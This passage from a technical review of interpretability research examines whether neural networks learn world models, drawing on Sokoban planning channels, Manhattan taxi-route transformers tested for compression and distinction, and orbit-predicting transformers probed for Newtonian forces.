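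Bush and colleagues also edited the agent's plan. In 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, they added the probe's "never" direction along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. When they made these edits at the third layer, the agent took the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% when they used random directions of similar size. For routes where the agent pushed a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

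Those levels were simple and handmade, but Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used difficult standard levels in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their probe predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. Edits to the network's activations redirected a box as intended 49.3% of the time. The rate was 82.5% when success in any one of three alternative directions counted.

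They also explained why the agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level, although every step reduces its reward. The circles apparently give the network time to compute. The plan improved faster during them than at comparable times, and making the agent stand still for the first six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles.

### How the network builds a route

The follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), traced the plan to the weights that construct it. The paper found that individual channels store the plan directly. For instance, a high value at one square of a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box on that square to the right.

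Suppose a box stands several squares to the left of a target. The input weights first activate "box right" next to both. Small grids of weights, called kernels, then copy this activation one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two segments meet. Weaker kernels pass activation between directions, which allows turns. These kernels form part of a transition model, because they encode where a push would take the box.

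Walls produce negative values. If a route runs into a wall, the same kernels carry the negative value back along the route and erase the route, so another can replace it. When the researchers made these negative values positive, they prevented the erasure in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves and in 48.9% of cases in channels for moves within about ten steps. When two routes compete for the same box, each direction's channel suppresses the others, and the strongest remains.

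This mechanism also bears on whether the network searches, that is, generates several plans and selects the best. The 2024 study found no sign of search, though the researchers had low confidence in that conclusion. The later work found that the network chooses between competing routes, but it does so by activation strength, without measuring their length. Shorter routes normally win because they connect sooner. When the researchers started one level with two partly built routes, each two squares from completion, the network chose the 13-step route over the 7-step one.

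The account also explains a failure on large boards. After the researchers replaced the output stage, which accepts only the 10×10 boards used in training, the network solved some larger levels. But it failed on simple zigzag corridors on boards 16×16 and larger, because the activation faded along the route. If each copy kept 80% of the previous value, for example, only 11% would remain after ten squares. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 would raise the 80% to 96%, leaving 66% after ten squares. When the researchers made this change in the real network, it solved zigzags up to 25×25. A larger factor could make the activations chaotic.

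### How much the account covers

Taufeeque and colleagues assigned a role to 75 of the network's 96 channels. They classed 59 as path channels, which hold the plan. Erasing these channels' memory between steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

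The labels are less exact than the short description suggests. When the researchers predicted each channel's activation from the board and the agent's future moves, the correlation with the actual activations was 66.4% for box channels and 48.0% for channels that combine several directions. When they used the board alone, the correlation was below 20% for every channel. These figures are lower limits, because the predictions used a weighted sum and ignored routes that the network evaluated and discarded.

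The account leaves some behaviour unexplained. It doesn't predict when the agent will push one box part of the way, switch to another and then come back to the first. Moving the agent or an obstacle by one square can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. A stricter test of the account would be to write the procedure it describes as a program and count how often the program chooses the same move as the network.

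Even so, this is stronger evidence for a compact computation than there is for Othello-GPT's disc colours. The account identifies the weights responsible, and it correctly predicted the effects of changing the weights, the starting plan and the board size. If the network had only memorised a collection of Sokoban patterns, there would be no reason to expect that strengthening a few kernels would extend routes across unfamiliar boards. The researchers also found similar channels and kernels in four other networks they trained separately.

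### What recurrence and shared weights contribute

Some of this compactness comes from the network's convolutional design. In Othello-GPT, the rule for discs below A4 does not work elsewhere on the board. Convolution makes such a local rule almost impossible, because a kernel that extends a route at one square does so at every other square, apart from edge effects. The kernel's uniformity across the board is therefore not evidence that training tends to produce general rules.

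The four directions are a better test, since nothing in the design makes the network treat them alike. It learned similar but not identical mechanisms for them. It has three channels for pushing boxes up, six for down, five for left and six for right, and when two routes are equally good, it favours down over right. A short description can still cover these four versions of one rule, but it has to list their differences.

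A recurrent network can reuse the same weights at successive stages of a computation instead of storing a separate copy for each. The Sokoban network applies nine layers in sequence before each move but stores weights for only three, and it can continue planning an unfinished route before the next move. Othello-GPT has to finish within eight layers, each with its own weights. Leela can't repeat a layer either, which may be why its 78 heads for knight, bishop and rook moves are spread through the network. Each of those heads still applies the same weights to all 64 squares, and the input already encodes which squares a piece could reach from each square, so Leela has some of the weight sharing that a convolution provides.

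A network can form a plan without recurrence. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also found an editable plan in a ResNet, a convolutional network that does not carry activations from one step to the next. Their other main findings did not hold for the ResNet. Recurrence may therefore matter more for refining a plan and extending it over long distances than for representing one.

These designs also make an algorithm easier to find. Researchers knew in advance where Leela would store facts about h4, and they could view a Sokoban channel as a map. In a transformer that reads move lists, they first had to learn a separate set of directions for every square. This difficulty may partly explain why we lack a short account of such a model.

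Existing studies can't separate the effects of network design from those of the task. Unlike Othello-GPT, the chess and Sokoban networks received the board as input and learned to win. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that a transformer might learn a different algorithm even for Sokoban. Training recurrent and non-recurrent networks on the same levels, with and without weights shared across squares, would show which of these features makes the learned procedure shorter.

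## Street maps in models trained on Manhattan taxi routes

Researchers can test whether a network treats the same state consistently by looking only at its outputs. Vafa, Chen and colleagues designed two such tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) and applied them to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. The networks almost always predicted legal turns, but they often allowed different continuations after two routes to the same intersection. Later researchers found an accurate street map inside one of these networks and traced many of its errors to the network's internal record of the taxi's location.

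### When two states are different

The tests apply to any world that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. Such an automaton has a finite set of states, a finite set of tokens and a transition function δ, which gives the next state q′ for each state q and token a:

q′ = δ(q, a)

An illegal token leads to a reject state with no way out. Othello fits this definition, and so does a street map.

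The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, determines how many states an automaton needs. Two histories lead to the same state if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. The counter on a row of five squares has ten combinations of square and direction, but it needs only five states because only the number of free squares ahead matters. For example, square 5 facing right and square 1 facing left allow the same strings.

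The shortest continuation that separates two states can be very long. In cumulative Connect-4, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with room is a legal move. Suppose a program ignores the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7. If the columns are n discs high, the share of states with no full column is

(n / (n + 1))⁷

For n = 1,000, every move the program predicts is legal in 99.3% of states, although it has no information about the board. The empty board and a board with one disc in the first column are different states, but the shortest sequence that is legal from one and not the other is 1,000 moves in that column.

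Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the automaton if it allows exactly the legal tokens after every legal sequence. The Connect-4 program shows that a model can come close to meeting this standard while recovering very little of the automaton.

### The compression and distinction tests

A language model gives almost every token some probability, so the tests need a threshold. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above 1%.

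The compression test takes a state and two routes of equal length that lead to it. It samples 30 complete continuations from the model after the first route, then checks whether the model also accepts all of them after the second. The pair fails if the model rejects even one token.

The distinction test uses routes to two different states. Let B be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from the first state but not from the second, and let B′ be the set of shortest continuations that the model accepts after the first route but not after the second. Then

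recall = share of B that the model accepts after the first route and rejects after the second

precision = share of B′ that is legal from the first state and illegal from the second

Both tests are necessary. The Connect-4 program accepts the same moves after any history, so it passes every compression test, but its recall is zero.

### Three kinds of route

The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. A route consists of an origin, a destination, a list of directions and an end token, which is legal only at the destination. The state is therefore the current intersection and the destination, which gives about 21 million states. A table of the streets and one rule about stopping generate all these states, so there is a compact description for a network to learn.

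Vafa and colleagues trained separate models on three sets of routes:

- The shortest-path set has 2.9 million routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides in 2014.
- The noisy set has 31 million routes. The researchers varied the street lengths to imitate traffic, then found the shortest paths again.
- The random-walk set has 91 million routes, each made of random legal turns from a random starting point.

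The models produced valid routes for 96–99% of new origin-destination pairs. The shortest-path model found the shortest route 97% of the time.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
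| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three trained models score nearly perfectly on the first two measures. Their scores differ sharply on the new tests, and even the random-walk model fails the compression test for half the states.

The low recall of the first two models partly results from their task. A good predictor of shortest paths should give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, and the test then scores the model as if it had classified that turn as illegal. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* makes the same point about chess models trained on strong games, whose training does not separate illegal moves from bad ones. The task doesn't explain the compression scores, because the shortest way from an intersection to a destination is the same whichever route the taxi took to the intersection.

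### How severe is the compression score?

Suppose each continuation has 50 tokens, and the model rejects each token after the second route with a small independent probability r. With 30 continuations, a pair passes with probability

(1 − r)¹⁵⁰⁰

If r is 1 in 1,000, only 22% of pairs pass. The random-walk model's score of 0.50 corresponds to one disagreement in about 2,200 tokens, and the other two models' scores correspond to about one in 650 and one in 500. Even quite rare disagreements can therefore produce a low score.

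Vafa and colleagues point out that the random-walk model scores 100% when the continuations are only one token long, and conclude that only longer continuations reveal its faults. Rare errors that accumulate over longer continuations would produce much the same pattern. With one disagreement per 2,200 tokens, 30 single-token continuations would all pass about 99% of the time.

The results also depend heavily on the threshold. When the researchers lowered it from 1% to 0.01%, the random-walk model's compression rose from 0.46 (in a smaller sample) to 0.79, while its distinction recall was still 0.97. The model looks much closer to the true map on these figures. At 0.0001%, compression reached 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11, because such a low threshold also accepts many illegal turns. The other two models' recall never exceeded 0.34 at the four thresholds, so their failure does not depend on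 which threshold is used.

### The reconstructed map

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They generated 6,400 routes between random pairs of intersections and followed each one along the real streets. When a route included an illegal turn, their algorithm added a false street in that direction and chose the endpoint that let the rest of the route continue for longest. The map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have to pass over the streets between their ends.

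As a control, the researchers took valid routes and randomly relabelled one turn in about 20% of them, to match the share of the model's routes that were invalid. The map drawn from these routes looked much more like Manhattan. The model's errors are therefore more than isolated mistakes, and the strictness of the compression score can't fully account for them.

Even with the control, the distorted drawing could come from either a wrong map or a wrong location. In the control, the rest of the route after one relabelled turn still fits the taxi's true location, so the algorithm can account for the error with a short false street. If a network had the right map but the wrong location, its next turns would fit some other part of the city, and the algorithm would have to add stranger streets.

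### Detours

Next, the researchers replaced some of the models' turns with random legal ones. Each turn had a fixed probability of being replaced, and the replacement always left a way to reach the destination in time. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
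| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The 1% condition overrode 1% of the taxi's moves and left every street open, although Quanta Magazine described it as blocking 1% of the streets. The shortest routes average about 38 moves, so roughly 32% of them would contain at least one override (1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.32). The shortest-path model failed on 31%, so a single override was apparently enough to ruin most of the routes that contained one.

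The test is less demanding for the random-walk model because its training routes were full of aimless turns. When the researchers instead chose the legal turn that the model ranked lowest, its share of valid routes at the 75% rate fell to 0.51. Choosing the lowest-ranked legal move is still a fairly weak attack. In the chess study, it led the model trained on 10 million random games into an illegal move in 52% of games, less often than random moves did.

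### Othello and logic puzzles

Vafa and colleagues applied the same tests to the two Othello-GPTs. The synthetic model, trained on random games, scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for recall. The championship model, trained on tournament games, scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. Replacing 1% of moves with random legal ones cut the championship model's share of valid games from 1.00 to 0.66, and replacing 10% cut it to 0.05. The synthetic model's share stayed at 0.97 or above even with half the moves replaced.

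The synthetic model's result is strong evidence of consistency, but it is limited by how the researchers chose the pairs of histories. They simulated 1,000 random games and looked for boards that at least two games had reached. Random games soon diverge, so most of these boards must come from early in the game, and the two histories differ only in their first few moves.

The championship model's score of zero probably overstates its faults. Many legal moves are unlikely in a tournament, so their probabilities may lie close to the 1% threshold and cross it for reasons unrelated to legality. As in chess, earlier moves are also evidence about the players, so the probabilities should differ somewhat after the two histories. The detour results are clearer evidence of a real weakness because they measure only whether the games stay legal.

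The researchers also tested eight language models, all since superseded, on puzzles about seating three people in three chairs. Here the state is the set of arrangements that the statements so far allow. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 for compression. The best compression score was 0.53, for the largest version of Qwen 1.5, although the researchers write in the text that no model exceeded 0.40.

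The severity of the test can't explain these results as easily, because each pair of prompts involved only five further statements. If GPT-4's errors were independent, it would have had to judge about 27% of statements differently after two equivalent descriptions. The wording of the prompts could account for some of these differences, since the researchers could test these models only through their written answers.

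### A street map inside the network

In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues analyzed the activations of Vafa and colleagues' 48-layer random-walk model. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average to get a vector. At layer 18, these vectors identified the taxi's location at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

To test whether the network uses this record, the researchers chose pairs of intersections, X and T, each one move from the destination but in different directions. When the taxi reached X, they subtracted the vector for X and added the vector for T. The network then chose the move that would be right from T in 93% of cases, compared with 8% when they used the vectors of random intersections.

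They also tested whether the network represents the streets between intersections. They added an intersection's vector to a prompt containing almost no other information about the route, supplied a move, and checked which intersection's vector grew most. That vector corresponded to the correct next intersection for 76.6% of 8,934 streets. In a second test, they trained one linear probe for each of the eight directions to predict where a move would lead. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training.

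The network also uses its earlier location estimates to work out the current one. When Beckmann and colleagues erased the location information stored at earlier moves, the accuracy of the current location fell from 99.8% to 14.8% on routes of about 30 moves. When they kept the last six locations, accuracy was 91.7%. The network seems to use a short procedure that combines recent locations with the latest move, which would be hard to explain if it had only memorised routes.

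We still lack a short description of the weights that carry out this procedure. Each of the eight street probes is a matrix with about 2.6 million entries, while a plain table of the map takes only 9,846 lines. The probes show that the network contains most of the street connections, but not that it stores them compactly.

A separate mechanism guides the taxi towards its destination. The researchers found a plane in the residual stream that encodes the compass bearing of the goal. When they removed it, the network reached 23% of destinations 18 to 32 moves away, down from 94%, but 99.5% of its moves were still legal.

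### Why an accurate map can give inconsistent routes

The network's vectors for 4,516 intersections overlap, with 90% of their variation contained in 244 dimensions. When the signal for the taxi's true location is weak, the vector for another intersection can become stronger, and the network may then predict a move that is legal there but not at the true location. In many cases, though, the network misplaces the taxi and still predicts a legal next turn, partly because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar vectors.

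The errors are concentrated in situations that were rare in training. Training routes began a median of nine moves from the destination, while the pairs used to draw the map were a median of 32 moves apart. States at least 60 moves into a route and at least 20 from the destination made up 0.1% of the training distribution and 5.4% of the states on the test routes, but 57.4% of the cases in which the taxi left the map.

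Beckmann and colleagues then examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The network's activations indicated the correct shared intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test, so the failures must arise later, during the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved the destination, compression fell from 0.983 for the nearest destinations to 0.167 for the farthest.

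Longer continuations give the network more chances to fail, but its rate of illegal moves also rose, from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand. For goals 31 to 45 moves away, the rate was 1.18 per thousand and the median continuation was 83 moves long. If illegal moves were independent and each caused a disagreement, about 5% of pairs would pass, but 70% did. Either the errors cluster in certain pairs or the network often accepts the same illegal moves after both routes.

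The second possibility means that a high compression score can also be misleading. Early in training, a smaller model had a compression score of 0.40, although only 1.8% of routes stayed on the map.

Finally, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the vector for the true location after every move. This raised compression from 0.52 to 0.69, closing about a third of the gap to a perfect score. Poor tracking of the location is therefore one cause of the inconsistency, but most of the gap remains unexplained. Beckmann and colleagues have good evidence that the network contains an accurate map, but Vafa and colleagues' tests still describe its behaviour correctly, because a user following its directions would meet the same errors whichever part of the network caused them.

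### Retraining for consistency

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained narrower 48-layer transformers on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. With ordinary training, compression was 0.65. They then added a small network f that had to predict the transformer's next final-layer vector from its current one and the next token x:

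ĥₜ₊₁ = hₜ + f(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

This rewards the transformer for keeping all the necessary information about the past in its current vector, as an automaton does. Compression rose to 0.71, and the effective dimension of the final-layer vectors fell from 160 to 53.

Teoh and colleagues tested only pairs up to 50 moves apart, so that failures of long-range planning would not count as faults in the map. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the original tests on the released models, the compression score was 0.52 with ordinary training, the same as the original random-walk model's, and 0.56 with the extra objective. Most of the apparent improvement over the earlier study therefore seems to come from testing on nearer destinations.

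Training that brings histories together can also create false links. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a very small model on two paths, A → C → E and B → D → E. Training it to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the link from A to D, a step that never occurs in the data. A distinction test is meant to catch this kind of error.

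### Random routes and purposeful ones

The comparison between the noisy shortest-path and random-walk models is the clearest evidence that the kind of training data matters. Both have 1.5 billion parameters, and the noisy model processed more tokens in training (8.4 billion, counting repeats, compared with 4.7 billion), yet its compression score was a tenth of the random-walk model's. Using the same method on both, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 17% of intersections from the noisy model's activations, compared with 99.6% from the random-walk model's. However, the random-walk set contained three times as many different routes, so variety may have helped as well as randomness.

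The two Othello models are a weaker comparison, because the one trained on synthetic games learned from more than 100 times as many. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast in other transformers trained on spatial tasks. Those trained on exploratory data formed map-like representations, while those trained on goal-directed data used methods that depended on the path taken. Further training on random walks helped a goal-directed model generalise, but the model apparently kept its path-dependent method.

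A model trained on purposeful routes can still learn part of a world model. Both shortest-path models learned to represent the direction of the destination nearly as accurately as the random-walk model did, although they represented intersections and streets poorly. Direction and familiar sequences of turns may be enough to follow an ordinary shortest route, but a detour takes the taxi to places where they aren't enough.

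Random training data seems to help mainly because it covers more states. The chess model trained on Lichess games, for example, was much easier to force into an illegal move when games began from unfamiliar positions. The random-walk taxi model rarely saw routes in training where the taxi was still far from its destination after many moves. If coverage explains the benefit of randomness, adding such routes to the training data should raise the compression score without any change to the network or its objective. Beckmann and colleagues suggest training on these routes but have not yet tried it.

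## Laws of motion in models trained on planetary orbits

Kepler found in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, and decades later Newton explained those ellipses with a general law of force. A network that predicts orbits well could rely on either account or neither. In 2025, Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan trained a transformer that predicted planets' positions almost perfectly but could not learn to predict the forces on them. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that the format of the data and the length of the network's memory explain much of this failure.

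### Testing what a network learns next

The compression and distinction tests examine the outputs of a finished network, but in the 2025 study, Vafa and his co-authors wanted to know what a network does when it has to learn something new. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says that Kepler's and Newton's models predicted orbits about equally well, but that Newton's ideas also applied to new tasks.

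Their method, the inductive bias probe, uses fine-tuning, which means training a finished network further on a new task. A small dataset fits many possible rules, and a learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to settle on. The probe works as follows:

1. Choose a proposed world model, in the form of a function φ that gives the state φ(x) for each input sequence x.
2. Create a small dataset D with labels that depend only on the state. For a board game, the researchers gave each board a random label of 0 or 1.
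3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on D. Call the result m_D.
4. Apply m_D to new sequences and compare its guesses for pairs of them.
5. Repeat this for many datasets and average the results. The researchers used 100 datasets of 100 examples each.

One score measures whether the network respects the state, and the other whether it distinguishes states:

R-IB = average over D of P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′))

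D-IB = 1 − average over D of P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

R-IB is high when two sequences that lead to the same state get the same guess. D-IB is high when the guess for one state reveals little about the guess for another. On both rescaled measures, a perfect model scores 1 and an uninformative model scores 0. A network that gave every sequence the same label would do perfectly on R-IB and fail D-IB completely.

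For orbits, the labels were weighted sums of the numbers that make up the state. The researchers compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state and learned from the same labels. For pairs of sequences whose oracle predictions were a distance d apart, they measured

IB(d) = average |m_D(x) − m_D(x′)|

A network that generalises from the state should give IB(d) ≈ d.

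### Accurate positions and wrong forces

The training data consisted of 10 million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. Half the sequences recorded positions every week and half every six months. The researchers divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the average distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens.

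The model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. One step ahead, their mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline in which each planet stays where it is. At 100 steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. On the inductive bias probe, the network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar ones. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict a specific function of the state, the gravitational force

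F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses, and r is the distance between the bodies. They started with the eight planets of our solar system and provided the true force for 1% of the observations. The predicted arrows often had the wrong length and direction. With the same labels, an oracle that copied from the two most similar labelled states predicted the forces well.

Missing information is unlikely to explain this failure. The researchers scaled the force vectors so that the largest in each orbit had length one, which removes the masses from the calculation. The correct vector always points from the planet to the Sun, and its length depends only on the distance between them.

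They also fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and looked for a formula that fitted its predictions. They used symbolic regression, a search through combinations of simple operations such as addition, multiplication and sine. The search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time. For the network, it returned a different formula for each of five samples, including

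F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five formulas left out the distance. The researchers concluded that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

The formulas are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they appear. Each of the five samples consisted of 1,000 random points from one fine-tuned network's predictions on the same pool of test systems. If those predictions followed no simple formula, a search limited to short formulas could return a different poor fit for each sample, even though the network computed a single function. The results show that Newton's law does not summarise the network's predictions, without establishing that the network switches between laws.

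The size of the force is also harder to predict than its direction. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, and the planets' masses varied by a factor of 10,000, so positions alone do not determine the force. The researchers compensated by providing two labelled observations from each test system. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the masses affect the motion more clearly. That network's inductive bias was still poor, and the search returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

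OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, gave similar results in a smaller experiment. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions and the forces at ten of them, and had to predict the other forces. Most of their answers were poor, but the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces.

### The probe applied to lattices and Othello

The researchers also tested five kinds of network on simpler worlds. One was a lattice, in which an agent steps left, steps right or stays put, much like the counter on a row of squares. The table shows three of the five. LSTM and Mamba-2 compress the past into a running summary, while a transformer can look back at every earlier token.

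| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.456 | 0.718 | 0.438 | 0.681 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.244 | 0.785 | 0.468 | 0.896 |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |

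The lattice in the table has five squares. The networks scored well on lattices with two or three squares and worse on larger ones, and the transformer did worst. In Othello, training the transformer on 20 million games left its R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB, although its top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time.

The untrained transformer's scores may partly reflect the design of the Othello test. The test used 210 ten-move openings, all with the same moves in different orders, and the shorter sequences within them. An untrained transformer probably responds mostly to which moves were played and much less to their order. That is enough to tell most of these short sequences apart and to treat many routes to the same board alike.

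### Boards that allow the same moves

The researchers explain the Othello result by saying that training on next moves teaches a network to group boards by their legal moves. They call these groups next-token partitions of the state. In the five-square lattice, for example, the three middle squares all allow the same three tokens, so the partition has only three groups. A network that used these groups would always predict legal tokens, but it would confuse squares at different distances from the edge.

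They fine-tuned networks to output the whole Othello board and found that the predicted board often had the right legal moves even when some of its discs were wrong. Some of this is inevitable, because a correct board always gives the right moves and many discs don't affect any legal move. As a more direct test, they split D-IB into pairs of different boards with the same legal moves, where the pretrained transformer scored 0.458, and pairs with different legal moves, where it scored 0.625. The transformer was therefore more likely to give two boards related labels if they allowed the same moves, and the other four kinds of network showed the same pattern.

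The effect is real, but it can't explain the low D-IB in Othello. The overall score of 0.624 is an average over all pairs and is almost the same as the score for boards with different legal moves, so boards with the same legal moves must make up only about 1% of the pairs. The network also failed to separate many boards for which its own predictions differ.

### Passing one test and failing the other

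Vafa's earlier tests gave the synthetic Othello-GPT nearly perfect scores for compression and distinction. A similar network can still do badly on the inductive bias probe because its activations contain information beyond the board, such as which moves led to it. The layers that predict moves may not use that extra information, but the network can start using it after fine-tuning.

Suppose the activations hold two numbers, s for the state and u for a detail of the route. The original output depends only on s, so the network passes the compression test. A new output ws + vu then has to learn from two examples, one with s = 1, u = 3 and label 1, and the other with s = −1, u = −3 and label −1. Any weights with w + 3v = 1 fit both. Ordinary training that starts from zero finds the smallest such weights, w = 0.1 and v = 0.3. For a new sequence with s = 1 and u = −3, the output is

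0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × (−3) = −0.8

The first example and the new sequence have the same state, but they get opposite labels. The network stores the state perfectly, and a probe trained on enough varied examples would find it. Fine-tuning used the route instead because the route varied more and happened to match the labels.

This is why the probe's Othello result does not contradict Garg's finding that linear probes read the board in mine/theirs coding with about 99% accuracy. MIT's article reports that networks trained on Othello do badly at inferring the arrangement of the pieces, but this applies to their predictions after fine-tuning. Linear probes can read the arrangement from the activations.

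The scores also depend on the number of fine-tuning examples. With 10 labelled examples instead of 100, the pretrained transformer scored 0.862 for R-IB and 0.363 for D-IB. With 500, it scored 0.578 and 0.853. The same network can therefore seem to merge different boards or to split identical ones. The researchers accept that they are testing a learning algorithm, including how its weights change, and not just a fixed set of activations. That is reasonable if the aim is to adapt a network to new scientific problems. To find out what the network already contains, they could train a linear probe on the same labels.

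D-IB has another problem as a measure of knowledge. Someone who knew the board perfectly might still guess that two boards differing by one disc have the same label, because most useful facts about a board are the same for both. The labels in this test are random, so they give no reason to prefer such guesses, but D-IB counts the guesses as failures to distinguish states.

The researchers' transfer experiment suggests that this matters. They trained the networks to predict three real facts about the board, such as whether black or white has more discs. On that task, the pretrained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for an untrained one. Pretraining improved accuracy for all five kinds of network on all three tasks, although it had lowered D-IB for all five in the main test.

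The paper reports that networks with better inductive bias transferred better, based on correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between accuracy and the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB). It gives these correlations without their signs. Recalculating them from the published scores gives almost the same sizes, but all three are negative, even without the most extreme network, so networks with a higher ratio transferred worse. The Othello scores are therefore poor evidence that pretraining fails to teach a reusable representation of the board. The orbit results do not depend on these scores, because in that experiment the network failed to learn a specific physical quantity.

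### Seven thousand unrelated bins

Liu and colleagues looked for the cause of the orbit failure in the released network. Before training, the vectors for two neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the starting vectors of all the bins and recovered each coordinate with an R² of about 0.86.

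That sounds high, but it describes a very rough map. If positions are spread evenly over 100 AU, their standard deviation is about 29 AU, so the typical error is

√(1 − 0.86) × 29 ≈ 11 AU

which is more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. The Earth's whole orbit is only 2 AU across. Liu and colleagues argue that a network can't compute r for the law of gravitation without an accurate map.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The probe covered only the vectors that enter the first layer, and it weighted all bins equally, including those near the edge, which few orbits reach. Later layers must contain precise information about position in some form, because the network predicts the next position almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map might be stored nonlinearly.

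To study how such maps form, they trained small transformers on sine waves, with V bins and D training tokens. The error in the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33)

so doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Making the vectors longer than about eight numbers hardly helped. This formula does not hold at large scale. With 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it would predict an almost perfect map, while the released orbit network's error was 0.14. Liu and colleagues also found that improvement slowed sharply with more data, and that using 128 bins instead of 7,000 helped far more than extra data or longer vectors.

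They then dropped the bins and had the network read and predict coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and his co-authors had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found that small errors build up when the network continues from its own predictions, until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. They fixed this by adding random noise ε to the past positions during training, while still requiring the correct next position:

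L = Σ ‖rᵢ₊₁ − f(rᵢ + σεᵢ, …, r₀ + σε₀)‖²

Here f is the network and σ sets the amount of noise. A moderate σ worked best. With the best σ and the best number of bins for each amount of training data, this version always predicted orbits more accurately than the one with bins. Without noise, it could do worse than the one with bins given plenty of data, which may explain the earlier preference.

### Kepler with a long memory, Newton with a short one

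Training on continuous coordinates was not enough for models to learn Newton's law. Liu and colleagues trained networks with access to either the last 100 positions or only the last two, then probed them for quantities describing the force and for quantities describing the shape and orientation of the elliptical orbit.

| Positions the network can see | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
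| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

They call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. At intermediate lengths, the probes' scores shifted steadily from one pattern to the other.

A short calculation shows why memory matters. For a small time step Δt, Newton's law gives

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − Δt² GM r(t)/|r(t)|³

where M is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A network that sees only two positions has to compute this last term, or something equivalent, to predict the next one. With 100 positions, it can instead work out the ellipse

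r = a(1 − e²) / (1 + e cos(θ − ω))

from the points it has seen and continue along it. Here r is the distance from the sun, θ is the planet's direction, a is half the ellipse's length, e is how elongated it is, and ω is its orientation.

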